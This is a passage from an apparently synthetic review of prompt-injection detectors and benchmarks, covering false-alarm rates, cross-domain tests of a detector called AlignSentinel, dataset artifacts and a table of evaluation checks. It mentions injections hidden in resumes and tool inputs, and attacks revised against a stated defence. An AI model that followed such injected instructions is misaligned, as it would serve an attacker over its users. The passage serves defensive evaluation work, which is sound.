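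Another experiment shows more directly that the origin of a text matters. The strongest detector in the study scored 0.988 on the main test, by the same F measure that Damianakis and Psounis used for label agreement. Yet it flagged 31.4% of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections and 48.1% of similar prompts written by Shire and Kim, who made the benchmark. They then added 419 of their own harmless prompts to the training data. The false alarm rate on their own test prompts fell to 0.1%, but the rate on the public prompts fell only to 31.0%. Testing only on their own prompts would have missed the remaining false alarms on public ones.

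### A detector that works better across fields

*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that detectors can work in domains they were not trained on. The paper introduces a benchmark with eight application domains, including coding, shopping, teaching and messaging. The researchers trained their detector on four domains and tested it on the other four, then swapped the groups. With Qwen3-8B, the better version of the detector missed at most 1% of attacks, and its false-alarm rate rounded to zero.

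The benchmark's design may explain part of this success. GPT-4o generated the material for all eight domains under one plan, so text on a subject new to the detector could still have a familiar style. When Jia and colleagues tested the detector on an outside benchmark, IHEval, the better version missed 4% to 10% of direct injections and a simpler version missed 10% to 16%. The researchers suggest that the detector missed these injections because IHEval's system prompts often contain only one rule, such as a ban on commas.

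AlignSentinel also uses more information than the detectors in PIDS-Bench, which receive only the text they classify. It measures how the model's attention connects that text to the system prompt or the user's request, so it can distinguish an instruction that conflicts with the task from one that supports it, such as a grammar tool's advice to use the active voice.

Two results suggest that this extra information helps. On the part of IHEval where instructions arrive through tools, both versions missed at most 3% of attacks, even though a different team made the test. On the researchers' own benchmark, a rival classifier with the same training data missed 72% of direct injections in the teaching domain, though it did much better in most others, so surface style was not enough to solve the benchmark easily. The good results across domains therefore probably come partly from the common design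 and partly from the better detector. Researchers could separate the two effects by testing AlignSentinel on the court cases and code from PIDS-Bench, with a suitable system prompt for each.

### Checks to run and publish

The maker of a dataset can prevent the most obvious misleading pattern while building the dataset. Suppose the maker puts injections into 1,000 resumes written by a language model and uses 1,000 real resumes as the harmless examples. A detector could classify every resume correctly by recognising machine-written text. If the maker includes every resume both with and without an injection, that detector will be right only half the time. The clean copies can also serve as controls in tests of screening models.

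When splitting the data into training and test sets, the maker must keep the pairs together and do the same for all rewritten versions of a text. Shire and Kim put each such group entirely in one set, so a detector cannot succeed by remembering a close copy. In Fomin's collection, 10.5% of the texts, all harmless, had exact duplicates in another dataset, so a dataset held out for testing sometimes contained texts that were also in the training data.

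| Question | Check | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Which attacks are missing? | Label each template by target, delivery and construction | The number of distinct templates in each cell, and the reason for leaving any cell empty |
| Would attackers facing a defence write different attacks? | Let people or programs revise attacks against a stated defence | The defence, the number of tries and the attacks that succeeded |
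| Do copies inflate the results? | Search for exact and near duplicates within and between sources | The number removed, and the family of each remaining text |
| Can a detector recognise the source? | Train a classifier to name the source, and another to predict the label from length and format alone | Both accuracies, next to the accuracy of always guessing the commonest answer |
| Does a detector work on a new source? | Leave out each source in turn | The result for every source, not only the average |
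| Does it work at a fixed threshold? | Choose the threshold on one source and keep it for the others | Missed attacks and false alarms for each source and field |

Counting distinct templates is more informative than counting attack instances because a program can insert hundreds of tool names into the same sentence, as in Agent Security Bench.

A classifier can identify prompts' sources with high accuracy just because most of them come from one source. In PIDS-Bench, a text classifier correctly identified the source of public security-related prompts 79.4% of the time, but always choosing the largest source would have been right 76.1% of the time. The same comparison makes the 96.6% in Fomin's study look much more serious.

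False alarms should have their own column because attacks are much rarer in most real systems than in a test set. Shire and Kim calculate that if one input in 1,000 were an attack, only about 7% of their strongest detector's alarms would be real. A law firm would also want the false-alarm rate for legal documents, since a detector that works well on medical text may block a quarter of court judgments.
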